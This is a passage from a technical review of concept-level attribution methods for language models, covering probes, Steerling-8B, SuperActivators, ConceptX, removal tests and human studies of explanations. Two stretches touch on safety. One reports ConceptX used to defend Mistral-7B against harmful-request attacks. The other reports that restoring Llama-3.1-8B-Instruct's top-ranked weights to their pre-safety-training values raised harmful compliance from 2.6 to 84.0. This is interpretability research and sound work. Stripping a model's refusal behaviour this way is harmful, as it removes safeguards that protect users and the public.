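| None (original reading) | 102.5 | 28.3 | −21.4 | 41.9 |
| Only in the probe's graph | −61.2; 0% | −40.4; 0% | +5.1; 0% | −12.0; 25% |
| Only in the token's graph | −0.7; 100% | +0.4; 100% | +0.5; 92% | 0.0; 100% |
| In both graphs | −66.0; 38% | −27.7; 30% | +10.2; 17% | −38.9; 67% |

Reasoning has the opposite sign because the probe's reading was negative on those prompts. Palit and colleagues conclude that a model uses separate circuits to encode a concept and to generate text.

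Between 46 and 60 percent of the features in each probe's graph also appear in the token's graph. For every concept except sentiment, removing these shared features changed the probe's reading more than removing those found only in the probe's graph. For truthfulness, removing the shared features changed the reading three times as much and changed the next token in two thirds of cases.

The method also makes some separation likely from the start. A feature that appears only in the token's graph was already found unimportant to the probe during tracing. Removing such features hardly affects the probe, which is reassuring but mainly confirms that the tracing works. Palit and colleagues compared the three groups only with the intact model. Removing the same number of random features would show whether a next token that changes in 100 percent of cases is remarkable. This comparison is especially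 needed because the groups unique to the token's graph were the largest, at about 300 to 540 features.

The output can change even when the figure is 0 percent. The probability of "removed" could fall from 90 to 60 percent, and it would still be the most likely token. The model might also write "removed" as before and then describe the message differently ten words later.

The results for Llama were weaker. Its truthfulness probe was right only 55 percent of the time, and removing the features unique to it had no measurable effect. For sentiment, the removal moved the reading from −0.47 to +2.40, which is five times as far from zero, although Palit and colleagues describe this as reducing its magnitude.

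### What a concept's word scores can explain

Even with these qualifications, the experiment gives reason for caution about concept-aware attribution. In Gemma, more than half of the toxicity reading could be removed without changing the next token, so a map of the words that produced that reading may explain very little about why the model wrote what it did. To explain the answer, the map must also show how the concept affects the output.

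Sometimes the goal is to explain the probe's reading itself. For example, if a company uses a toxicity probe to flag conversations, a moderator may want to know which words triggered a flag. Concept-Targeted Attribution suits this question well because the flag depends directly on the reading.

The method can also reveal that a probe measures something other than what its name suggests. The toxicity probe came from pairs of toxic and polite sentences with the same meaning. Palit and colleagues say this pairing prevents the probe from relying on topical keywords and isolates the intent to harm. But two first-layer features explain much of the probe's reading, one that responds to insults about intelligence and another that responds to swear words and slurs. This is unsurprising, since people would remove those words to make a sentence polite.

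The truthfulness probe similarly uses a feature for place names, probably because many of the false statements put cities in the wrong countries. One of the features most strongly associated with reasoning responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", which are common in the questions used to define reasoning.

Features can be misnamed too. The feature that Palit and colleagues describe as responding to swear words and slurs also appears in 87 of 100 graphs for film reviews, where it is about equally active on positive and negative reviews. There they describe it as a marker of film-review style, so at least one of the descriptions is incomplete.

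They also found that the shape of the graph predicts a probe's accuracy at each layer of Gemma, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This could help researchers choose a layer, but even a more accurate probe may detect something that the model doesn't use.

### Building the concepts into the model

The gap between a concept's activation and the output disappears if the model is designed so that its output is a sum of concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model, Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs.

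Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters. Unlike most chatbots, it learns during training to fill in some of the words in a text, which are hidden by a mask token. It writes text in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in several tokens of a block at once. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because a concept usually takes more than one token to express.

Just before the model scores the possible tokens, a concept module splits the hidden state into three parts:

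$$\bar h=\underbrace{\textstyle\sum_i k_iK_i}_{\text{known concepts}}+\underbrace{\textstyle\sum_j u_jU_j}_{\text{unknown concepts}}+\underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{residual}}.$$

Here $k_i$ is the activation of known concept $i$, between 0 and 1, and $K_i$ is its direction. There are over 33,000 known concepts, each with a name and a description. There are three times as many unknown concepts, which have no names and capture information that the known ones miss. The residual is what is left over.

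The score of token $y$ is the dot product of $\bar h$ with a fixed vector $W_y$, so concept $i$ contributes exactly $k_iK_i\cdot W_y$. If the service concept has an activation of 0.8 and its direction adds 2.5 to the score of "warmer" per unit of activation, the concept contributes 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.

Training such a model requires concept labels for an enormous amount of text, so Madsen and colleagues built an automatic labeller and ran it on more than a trillion tokens. It labels passages of roughly 150 to 256 tokens, without indicating where in the passage the concept occurs. The model therefore combines its token activations into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

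$$k^{\text{passage}}=1-\prod_t(1-k_t).$$

With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 at three tokens, the result is $1-0.9\times0.8\times0.1\approx0.93$, so one high activation is enough to match the label. This allows for concepts that appear only briefly, but the loss doesn't depend on whether the high activation is at the right token.

### Three kinds of attribution in Steerling-8B

**Input attribution** asks how much the score of an output token would change if a given input token were absent:

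$$\alpha_i=\ell_y(x)-\ell_y(x\text{ with token }i\text{ masked}).$$

The mask solves much of the earlier problem with padding because Steerling-8B learned from vast numbers of texts in which masks marked missing words.

In practice, Madsen and colleagues use integrated gradients with the mask as the blank. Their formula can be read in two ways. If only token $i$ moves from the mask to its real value, the integral equals $\alpha_i$ exactly, and masking the token and running the model once more would be simpler. If all the tokens move together, as in ordinary integrated gradients, the scores add up to the total change but no longer equal the effect of removing each word. Their claim that the path passes through states the model saw in training is true only of its ends, because no training text contains a token halfway between the mask and "rude".

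**Concept attribution** measures each concept's contribution to an output passage by adding up $k_iK_i\cdot W_y$ over the passage's tokens. The calculation is exact, but it covers only the last step of the computation and doesn't show that a concept's name is right. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the variable for "sports" could also contain information about gender, which is the leakage problem of concept bottlenecks. To discourage this, they replaced some predicted concepts with the labelled ones during training.

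Training-data attribution retrieves passages from the training data that resemble the output. Madsen and colleagues say that this measures similarity, not influence. The chatbot might have given the same answer without ever seeing the retrieved passages. They also argue that the similarity is meaningful if the model's own encoder computes it. However, a separate model produced the index of about 11 billion passages, and a small network translates between the two models.

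None of these definitions gives word scores for a single concept, but the architecture makes such scores easy to derive. A researcher could apply integrated gradients to the service term $k_iK_i\cdot W_y$ instead of the token's full score. The maps for all the concepts, plus one for the residual, would then add up to the ordinary map. The residual includes any influence that bypasses the concepts, whereas the maps in the BERT copy could miss influence that bypassed the four slices.

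Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 88 percent of the total size of the contributions to a token's score. That figure includes unknown concepts, so it doesn't show how much comes from concepts with names. If the known concepts, unknown concepts and residual contributed 2, 5 and 1 to a score, the measure would be 7/8, or about 88 percent, but named concepts would contribute only a quarter of the score.

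### The cost in task performance

Steerling-8B scored within about 10 percent of the average for open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training. The concept module makes up about 4 percent of Steerling-8B's parameters.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance. The other models had more training and different data, and most of the gap could come from those differences or from the unusual way Steerling-8B generates text. Some of Steerling-8B's early weaknesses were unrelated to concepts. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell during training because the schedule masked too many words. A short period of extra training with a better schedule and data mix raised the score from 0.30 to 0.42.

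Comparisons between small models with and without the module are more informative. Madsen and colleagues trained such pairs across a thousandfold range of computing power and found no sign that the module's performance penalty grows with scale. They describe the penalty as a small, fixed offset. Loss fell slightly faster with computing power in the models that had the module, which they attribute to a handicap at the smallest sizes, where the concept library took up as much as 89 percent of the parameters.

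Full interpretability reduced performance more. Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual from a model with about a billion parameters, so that every prediction had to go through concepts, but performance fell enough that they kept the residual.

They also tested whether adding a concept's direction to the hidden states would make the model write about that concept. A language model judged the results for 72 concepts, with scores from 0 to 2:

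| Method | Concept present | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Adding the concept's direction | 1.07 | 0.97 |

Adding the direction worked on average, though it somewhat reduced quality, but about a third of the concepts didn't become active at any strength. The version tested had not yet gone through the later stage of training, which included practice with steering. The failures don't contradict the exact sum, because the researchers added the direction in earlier layers and the concept module often didn't register it. But they do show that a named direction at the end of a model doesn't guarantee control over the layers before it.

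### Using only the most active tokens

Most teams can't train a language model from scratch, so they have to look for concepts in one that is already trained. In *SuperActivators*, Goldberg, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied how the signal for a concept varies across the tokens of a text. They take a direction $v_c$ for the concept and compute an activation $z\cdot v_c$ for each token's hidden state $z$.

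Most of these activations were uninformative. In a comment expressing joy at a story about kindness, a few tokens had very high activations for "joy", but many others had activations just like those of tokens from texts without joy. The same pattern appeared in images. Goldberg and colleagues call the few tokens with extreme activations SuperActivators.

Averaging activations across an answer can fail when only a few tokens express the concept. Suppose a 20-token answer has two tokens with an activation of 6 for "poor service" and 18 with an activation of 0. Its average is 0.6, lower than that of an unrelated answer in which every token has an activation of 0.7. Taking the maximum instead gives 6 for the first answer and 0.7 for the second, which separates them easily.

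To find SuperActivators, the researcher looks at tokens that people have labelled as expressing the concept and sets a threshold that only the most active few percent of them exceed. The method counts a new text as containing the concept if any of its tokens passes the threshold. The table gives F1 detection scores for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct on three text collections. F1 is 1 when a method finds every case without false alarms.

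| Method | Sarcasm | iSarcasm | GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Last token | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| A random token | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Vector for the whole text | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| Asking the model directly | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| SuperActivators | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

SuperActivators did best on all three, though the lead on iSarcasm is within the margin of error. Goldberg and colleagues claim that only the extreme tokens carry a reliable signal. The GoEmotions results are consistent with that, since the best thresholds typically kept 2 to 10 percent of the labelled tokens, but on iSarcasm the best share was about 40 percent. Their main comparison omits the closest existing method, which also takes the maximum activation in each text but chooses the threshold differently, so some of the advantage may come from using a maximum.

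For attribution, the method averages the hidden states of the SuperActivators in a text and uses similarity to that average as the target, instead of the usual similarity to the concept's general direction. The new target should reflect how the concept appears in that text, for example as sarcasm about a delayed train.

Both targets were tested with nine attribution methods. On iSarcasm with Gemma-2-9B, integrated gradients matched the words that people had marked as sarcastic with an F1 of 0.84, up from 0.72. The other eight methods improved by similar amounts. The gains were smaller for an image model tested on photographs, where two methods did not improve.

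Part of the improvement may come from better detection rather than better word scores. If a text has no SuperActivators, the new method marks every word as irrelevant, which avoids false alarms in texts without the concept. A fairer comparison would apply the same rule to the usual target.

Matching human labels also doesn't show which words the model relies on, so Goldberg and colleagues added and removed words. The new target did better in these tests too, but they measured how well the hidden states still matched the concept, not what the model wrote. Like Concept-Targeted Attribution, the method explains why a concept is active but not whether it affects the answer.

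It could still help a researcher choose a site. They could swap the service direction at the most active tokens, leave the other tokens alone, and check whether the chatbot's advice changes. If it does, the gradient through those positions would give word scores for the answer. If it doesn't, the model may be using weaker signals of the concept elsewhere, even though these are less useful for detecting it.

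The most active tokens may also not be the words responsible for the concept. Attention moves information between positions, so the full stop after "the waiter was rude" could be very active because of the words before it. A map of the activations would then highlight the full stop, and the researcher would still need attribution to trace the signal back to "rude".

### Scoring the prompt from outside

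Users of a hosted chatbot usually can't see its hidden states. In *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025) propose ConceptX, a method that needs only prompts and answers. Its "concepts" are content words in the prompt, such as "waiter", not properties like the quality of service.

ConceptX keeps some of the content words and removes the others, or replaces them with neutral words or antonyms. It then generates a new answer and measures how similar that answer is to a target text $t$. If $S$ is the set of words it kept, $f(S)$ the new answer and $E$ a model that turns text into a vector, the similarity is

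$$v(S)=\cos\big(E(f(S)),\,E(t)\big).$$

A word's score is the average similarity to a target when the word is present minus the average when it is absent. The target can be the original answer, another reference text, or an aspect such as "harmful".

The choice of target can reverse the result. Take the prompt "Which career? You are a woman." and some invented similarities:

| Content words kept | Similarity to the original answer | Similarity to "woman" |
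|---|---|---|
| "career" and "woman" | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| "career" | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| "woman" | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With the original answer as the target, "career" scores 0.65 and "woman" 0.25. With "woman" as the target, "career" scores −0.05 and "woman" 0.35. "Career" accounts for most of the answer's subject matter and "woman" for its gendered content.

Amara and colleagues tested this on Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o mini, using 240 instructions followed by "You are a woman" or "You are a man". ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in more than half of cases for all three models. TokenSHAP, a similar method that scores every token, did so in fewer than 10 percent. ConceptX ranked the gender word first almost twice as often when the target was gender as when it was the original answer.

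ConceptX has an easier task here because it leaves out words such as "are" and "a", so fewer words can outrank the gender word. The test also assumes that gender affected each answer, so it counts a low rank for the gender word as a mistake by the method. But when the gender word was less important for GPT-4o mini, Amara and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was less biased. Deciding between these explanations requires a separate check of whether changing the gender changes the answer.

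They then used the scores to decide which word to edit. In one test, they removed the top-scoring word from prompts designed to make Mistral-7B give harmful answers:

| Defence | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Remove a random word | 38% |
| Remove TokenSHAP's top word | 31% |
| Remove ConceptX's top word | 24% |
| Remove the word that GPT-4o mini blames | 23% |
| Add a reminder to behave responsibly | 22% |

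The ConceptX row uses the original answer as the target. With "harmful" as the target, 32 percent of attacks succeeded, so using a more specific target doesn't always lead to a more useful word.

In another test, Amara and colleagues removed the word that each method rated most influential on the sentiment of a film review. On Gemma, removing TokenSHAP's choice changed the probability of the original sentiment by an average of 0.33, compared with 0.30 for the best version of ConceptX. On Mistral, ConceptX did slightly better, at 0.25 compared with 0.24. They suggest that Gemma relies more on words such as "not" and "without", which ConceptX ignores. However, they measured the changes with a separate sentiment classifier, so the results show more about which words affect that classifier than about which ones Gemma or Mistral used.

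A model's inputs and outputs are enough to find which words in a prompt change the answer. An auditor who wants to know whether a hosted chatbot gives women different career advice doesn't need its hidden states, and may only need to change "woman" to "man" in the prompt. ConceptX is most useful when the auditor doesn't know in advance which word to change. The number of word combinations doubles with each content word, from 1,024 for ten words to more than a million for twenty, so the method has to sample them.

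ConceptX isn't enough to explain how a word had its effect. It could show that "delicious" makes a chatbot more likely to recommend a restaurant, but not whether the chatbot incorrectly processed the word as praise of the service. Testing that requires locating where the model represents the concept of service.

| Approach | Access needed | Supervision | Was the site tested by intervention? | What the scores explain |
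|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-Targeted Attribution | Weights, and transcoders trained for that model | Texts with and without the concept | Partly: removing features that feed the probe changed its reading, but often not the next token | Why a probe detects the concept |
| Steerling-8B | Control over the model's training | Automatic concept labels for over a trillion tokens | Yes, by adding concept directions, though about a third of concepts did not respond before later training | How much each input word or concept contributes to an output token's score |
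| SuperActivators | Hidden states, and gradients for some attribution methods | Labelled examples to set the threshold | No, the tests changed the input | Which words make the concept active |
| ConceptX | Prompts and answers only | A target text or aspect | No, it doesn't use a site | Which prompt words bring the answer closer to the target |

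## Checking the maps against the model and with people

Testing whether a map describes the model accurately requires interventions on the model, while testing whether it helps readers requires an experiment with people. One test can't replace the other, because an accurate map may not help anyone and people can find a map helpful even when it is wrong about the model. For example, a service map with "rude" in red looks right to anyone who reads English, regardless of how the classifier uses the word.

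Wu and colleagues didn't check their maps against the model or with people. They inspected maps of one review to see whether the highlighted words suited each concept, and they report no numerical score for the maps' accuracy. The ICaCE-Error measures how well a swap predicts the effect of changing a concept, so it can't serve as that score. A swap copies the whole slice, and its result doesn't depend on which words in the source review gave the slice its value. Two versions of the model had almost the same ICaCE-Error, but their food totals for the same review had opposite signs.

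### Removing words and measuring the change through the site

The most direct check is to remove a word and see what happens. But if we simply delete "excellent" from the lobster review, the rating will fall mostly because of the food and the decor, which tells us little about the service map. We need the part of the change that passes through the service site, and an interchange intervention can isolate it:

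1. Remove the word, run the model on the shortened review, and save the service slice.
2. Run the model on the full review, but overwrite its service slice with the saved one.
3. Subtract the new rating from the original rating.

If $x$ is the review, $x_{-w}$ is the review without word $w$, and $H$ is the service site, the effect of the word through the site is

$$e_w=F(x)-F_{H\leftarrow H(x_{-w})}(x).$$

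Suppose the model gives the lobster review 3.9 stars, and the service map is also in stars. The numbers here are invented:

| Word | Score in the service map | Effect through the service site | Effect on the rating by all routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| rude | −0.70 | −0.75 | −0.85 |
| excellent | +0.30 | +0.25 | +0.90 |
| waiter | −0.25 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| lobster | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.10 |

The map is about right for "rude". It is also right that "excellent" raises the rating through the service site, but the word describes the food and decor, so this is the model's mistake. The map is wrong about "waiter", which sounds like a service word but changes nothing when removed. A reader who judged the map by eye would have accepted "waiter" and questioned "excellent". The same removal test would show whether "delicious" really raised the rating through service in Wu and colleagues' simpler copy.

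The scores and the effects of removing words don't have to match exactly, so it is more sensible to compare their signs and how they rank the words. In the earlier two-word example, "delicious" had a score of 2.5 in a model with perfectly clean sites, but removing it lowers the output by 3. Removing a word takes away its whole interaction with the other words, whereas integrated gradients splits the interaction between them.

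Removing one word at a time can also miss important words. If a review calls the waiter "rude, surly and unpleasant", removing one of these words may leave the rating low because the other two remain. The researcher should also remove the top words together and compare the effect with that of an ordinary interchange intervention. In the example, suppose that removing "rude", "excellent" and "waiter" together has an effect of −0.50 through the site, and that copying the service slice from a review that mentions none of the four topics has an effect of −0.55. The three words then explain most of what the site contributes. If removing them had an effect of only −0.10, the map would have missed the words that matter.

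Deleting a word can leave ungrammatical text, such as "Excellent lobster and decor, but waiter", and the model's response may partly reflect the bad grammar. Replacing the word with a neutral one, such as "tall", keeps the sentence grammatical and gives no opinion of the service, though "tall waiter" is an unusual phrase in a review.

### Counting words in the wrong map

One review isn't enough to judge a set of maps. For a larger test, people can mark which words in a few hundred reviews describe the service, the food, the noise and the ambiance. The researcher then measures how much of each concept's map falls on the words people marked for that concept.

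Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, did this for images. Their method is a close relative of concept-aware attribution. It passes the score for a detected object back through the network, keeps only the part that lies along a concept's direction at one layer, and carries that part back to the pixels. For a concept such as "wheel", they measured the share of positive attribution that falls inside the area people had marked as a wheel:

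$$\mu_c=\frac{\text{positive attribution inside the marked area}}{\text{all positive attribution}}.$$

For reviews, the formula should use absolute values, because complaints have negative scores. In the service map above, the absolute scores add up to 1.25, and "rude" and "waiter" account for 0.95 of that, so their share is 76 percent. They are two of the review's seven words, so their share would be 29 percent if the scores were spread evenly.

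This share measures agreement with people, which is not the same as accuracy about the model. "Waiter" raises the share even though it has no effect through the site, and "excellent" lowers it even though the map is right. Combining the labels with the removal test separates the two kinds of mistake:

| | Removing the word has an effect through the service site | Removing it has no effect there |
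|---|---|---|
| People say the word describes the service | The map and the model are both right | The map overstates the word |
| People say it describes something else | The model has mixed up two concepts | The map has put the word under the wrong concept |

The counts should be separate for each concept. An average over all four could hide a poor noise map, since few reviews mention noise.

Motzkus and colleagues also removed pixels in order of importance, which lowered the detection score much faster than removing random pixels. But one of the three main methods they tried for finding the concept's direction did especially well on this test and usually did worse on localisation. They suggest that its maps included other useful parts of the object and the background, so removing the top pixels damaged the detection for reasons unrelated to the concept. The same problem would arise with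 reviews if a researcher measured only the total change in the rating, because a "service" map that picked out the strongest words would score very well whether or not they were about service.

Their maps also led them to doubt that the "wheel" direction represents wheels in general. When they sorted the images by how much the detector used this direction, images with similar scores tended to show wheels of similar size, at similar angles and on similar vehicles. A service site might likewise respond strongly to complaints about rude waiters but only weakly to those about long waits, so it is worth checking whether the service map misses particular kinds of complaint.

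### Repeating the check with another blank, seed and site

A map that passes these tests may still depend on arbitrary choices. Three repetitions cover the main ones.

The researcher should compute the maps again, using neutral text instead of padding as the blank. If the top words or their signs change, the original scores partly reflected the padding. The removal test doesn't use a blank, so it can help the researcher decide which version to trust.

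The next check is to change the random seed. For a retrained copy, this means training it again and comparing the maps. For a site found by searching a finished model, it means repeating the search. *The Attribution Impossibility*, a 2026 preprint, argues that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when the features are strongly correlated. If "friendly" and "attentive" usually appear together, one copy may rely mainly on "friendly" and another on "attentive", with equal accuracy. Their maps would then differ, though each could be right about its own copy. In that case, the researcher should report that the two words matter together, without claiming that either one matters more.

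The last repetition uses a random site of the same size in the same layer. Each of the four slices in the BERT copy takes up a quarter of the vector, and a random quarter will carry some information about every opinion in the review, so its map won't be blank. It will probably look like a faint version of the ordinary map, with the strongest words on top. The service map is useful only if it gives a clearly larger share of its scores to service words than the random map does.

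These checks add a lot of work to a method meant to save effort, but for short texts they may be able to replace the map. A review of 24 tokens needs about 24 runs to collect the shortened versions' slices, then 24 partial runs for each concept. The gradient method uses 50 mixtures, each with a forward and a backward pass. Gradients have the advantage in longer texts and can divide credit among words that repeat the same point, but measuring the effects directly is reasonable for a two-sentence review.

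### What a gradient score can't establish

There are mathematical reasons to prefer direct measurement. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) studies attribution methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the total change from the blank. Linearity means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, another popular method, have both properties.

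They asked what a person can learn from a score about how the output responds when the feature changes a little. For example, the person may want to know whether raising the feature raises or lowers the output. Let specificity be the chance of correctly accepting "raises", and sensitivity the chance of correctly rejecting it, each for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

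$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Flipping a coin scores 0.5 on both, and always giving the same answer scores 1 on one and 0 on the other. So in the worst case, the score is no better than guessing.

A small example shows why. Suppose there is one input, which measures how strongly a review praises the food, and the blank is at 0. In model A, the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the input rises from 0 to 1. In model B, it rises to 1.2 when the input is 0.8, then falls back to 1:

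| | Score for an input of 1 | Output at 1 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 |

Completeness requires both scores to be 1. If the diner had written "tasty" instead of "delicious", moving the input to 0.9, model A's output would fall and model B's would rise. Nobody could predict this from the scores. Each score does equal the effect of removing the praise, which lowers both outputs by 1. With several words, a word's score need not equal the effect of removing that word, because completeness fixes only the sum of the scores.

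The theorem assumes that the blank lies outside the range of small changes and that the family of models is flexible enough to bend in this way, as neural networks are. It doesn't show that the scores fail for most models. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated that, for simple curves of the form $ax^n-x$ with random $a$, the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. That figure seems to assume a blank that averages zero. With $n=2$, an input of 1 and a blank of 0.8, the sign is wrong only about 2 percent of the time. A blank close to the input can therefore give the wrong sign much less often, which is another reason to prefer a neutral review to a row of padding.

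They then tested real networks on five tables of data and three collections of images, training ten networks for each and explaining 20 examples per network. They used each method for two tasks: telling whether raising a feature would increase the output, and telling whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every case. The choice of blank affected the results for integrated gradients. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was close to guessing.

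None of the data was text, and single pixels are much less meaningful than words. A reader of a review map also usually wants to know what a word contributed compared with leaving it out, and integrated gradients is better suited to that than to predicting the effect of a small change. Still, the experiments give little reason to trust a score to predict the effect of an edit it wasn't designed for.

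Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a concrete question and running the model enough times to answer it. In one of their examples with ten features, testing whether the output is sensitive to a small change takes roughly 20,000 runs if the test must detect more than 90 percent of sensitive cases with no false alarms. Answering questions about removing words from a review takes far fewer runs.

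### Limits that remain at a tested site

Restricting the gradient to a tested site gives the score a clearer meaning, but the theorem's worst case still applies. The theorem doesn't directly cover every concept map, because a single concept map isn't complete. However, if all the influence in a model passes through the service site, the service map is the same as the ordinary map, and its reader faces the problem that Bilodeau and colleagues describe.

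The site tests also don't check the step from the words to the site. Integrated gradients estimates that step using mixtures of the review and the blank, but the swap tests used only slices from real reviews. A site can therefore pass every swap test and still produce a misleading map.

### Gradient scores against interventions in language models

More recent work has compared gradient scores with interventions inside language models. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) aims to rank a model's components by how much they contribute to an answer. The components can be attention heads, feed-forward blocks or single neurons.

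The method learns the ranking through repeated interventions. Each training step picks a random number $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ highest-ranked components at their values for the base input, and moves the others towards their values for a source input. It then adjusts the ranking so that the model keeps its original answer. Because $k$ varies, the same ranking has to work for small and large sets of components, with each set contained in the next.

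Arora and colleagues tested this on the benchmark used for the 2025 shared task, in the track for finding the components responsible for a behaviour. Their method scored 5.6 on the official test, ahead of the runner-up's 1.95. It also beat integrated gradients and the other methods they tuned themselves.

The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark's score exaggerates their method's advantage over gradients. The score rewards components for pushing the model towards the original answer more strongly than the full model does, and it gives most of its weight to large sets of components. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25. They therefore added a measure called compactness, which gives more weight to small sets and counts only whether the model still prefers the original answer. On compactness, integrated gradients was close to their method and sometimes better, depending on the kind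 of component. Training their method more often on small sets could put it ahead of integrated gradients on compactness, but this lowered its benchmark score.

So gradients can be good at finding a small set of components that preserves an answer. The weaker gradient methods mostly agreed with the new method about attention heads but ranked feed-forward blocks very differently. Directly intervening on one component at a time gave rankings similar to the new method's, as did a version of integrated gradients that samples random points along the path.

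Another experiment tested how well the rankings isolate one behaviour. Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests during their later training. Arora and colleagues ranked the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by their contribution to these refusals, then returned the top 1 percent to their values from before that training. They compared their ranking with the one from the sampled version of integrated gradients:

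| Weights returned to their earlier values | Score for complying with harmful requests | Following instructions | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 74.7 | 81.0 |
| Top 1% by the learned ranking | 84.0 | 71.7 | 79.5 |
| Top 1% by gradients | 59.5 | 47.5 | 76.5 |

The gradient ranking found weights that matter for refusal, but changing them also seriously damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. In a smaller model, changing the weights picked by the gradient ranking cut the maths score from 29.5 to 10.5, while changing those picked by the learned ranking left it at 28.5. A word map could have the same weakness and give high scores to words that affect the rating through service but also affect other things.

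These tests rank components and weights, not words, so they are only indirect evidence about concept maps. The learned ranking also can't directly replace the maps, because it gives one order for a whole dataset, while a map has to explain a particular review. Arora and colleagues suggest training a network to produce rankings for individual examples, but they haven't built one.

### Experiments with readers

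A map can be accurate and still not help people. Researchers usually test whether an explanation helps by comparing how well people predict a model's behavior with and without it. For text, the results are mostly discouraging.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) reports more than 2,100 responses from people who used five explanation methods on text and tables. In one task, participants predicted the model's output for a new input. In another, they saw an input with its output and explanation, then predicted the output after the input was changed. No method clearly improved both kinds of prediction for text, although one based on prototypes improved predictions about changed inputs. Participants gave high ratings for quality to a method that combined several explanations, but it didn't clearly help them predict the model's output. Readers may therefore call a concept map intuitive without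 understanding the model any better.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) is the study closest to concept-aware attribution. A different team wrote *Matryoshka Attribution*. The 2021 study used integrated gradients on a BERT classifier, as Wu and colleagues did, but with one ordinary map per review. The classifier judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, which people get right only about 60 percent of the time.

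The 173 participants were split into groups of about 25. They guessed the model's prediction for a review, then edited the review to change that prediction without altering what the review said about the stay. During 20 practice reviews, they saw highlighted words after guessing and could watch the prediction change as they typed. The ten test reviews had no highlights. For some groups, the highlights came from a simple model that adds up word weights and was trained to imitate BERT. One of these groups also got a list of the 20 words most strongly associated with each class.

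| Explanation during practice | Correct guesses | Predictions changed in practice | Predictions changed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME, another attribution method | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Word weights from the simple model | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| Word weights and the word lists | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

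None of the explanations clearly improved people's guesses. Integrated gradients helped them edit reviews while the highlights were visible, but the benefit almost disappeared in the test. The estimated gain there was 1.2 percentage points (95 percent interval −6.7 to 9.1), so a modest benefit is still possible. Participants did pay attention to the highlights. In the integrated-gradients group, about half of their first deletions and substitutions were among the top fifth of highlighted words.

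The word lists worked much better. People seem to find it hard to work out a model's general behavior from separate maps, but they can use a summary of it. This suggests that concept-aware attribution could easily be improved by averaging the scores over many reviews and listing the words that most often raise or lower the rating through each concept. If "delicious" appeared high on the service list, readers would notice a problem that they might miss in a single map.

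Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*. Their classifier learns concepts without labels, then predicts the answer from how active each concept is. During training, a language model checks whether it can describe each concept and find it in new texts, and the classifier learns to favour concepts that pass.

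They asked 24 people to predict the output for 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles, first without an explanation and then with one:

| Explanation | Beer reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| Concept-Shap | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 78.3% |
| Cockatiel | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 98.3% | 86.7% |

These are large gains, but participants could see the explanation while they guessed. It showed how much each concept counted towards each class, and the classifier's output is a weighted sum of its concepts. A person could get the right answer by reading off which class had more support, without learning anything that would help with the next review. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues hid the highlights during their test for this reason. Participants also always answered first without the explanation, so some of the gain may come from practice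 or a second look.

The differences between the best methods are tiny. With 20 texts and three judgements of each, 98.3 percent is 59 correct answers out of 60, and 96.7 percent is 58. The study is reasonable evidence that people can read concept explanations, but not that this method is better than its closest competitor.

Arora and colleagues describe two earlier null results for images. Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2018) found that heat maps didn't help people predict how a model would answer questions about pictures. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) found that heat maps didn't affect people's trust in a model that guesses ages. Both studies used ordinary heat maps, not maps for separate concepts.

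Concept maps of images can help specialists find mistakes. Motzkus and colleagues used theirs to show that a detector relied on surfboards, skis and stop signs when detecting people. But they looked for these correlations themselves, and they had no comparison group to show whether others would find them, or find them faster than with ordinary maps.

### What this means for named, changeable and separable parts

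The argument for calling these representations intuitive is that people can name their parts, change them and consider them separately. The human studies provide some evidence on each point, but none of it comes from concept-aware maps.

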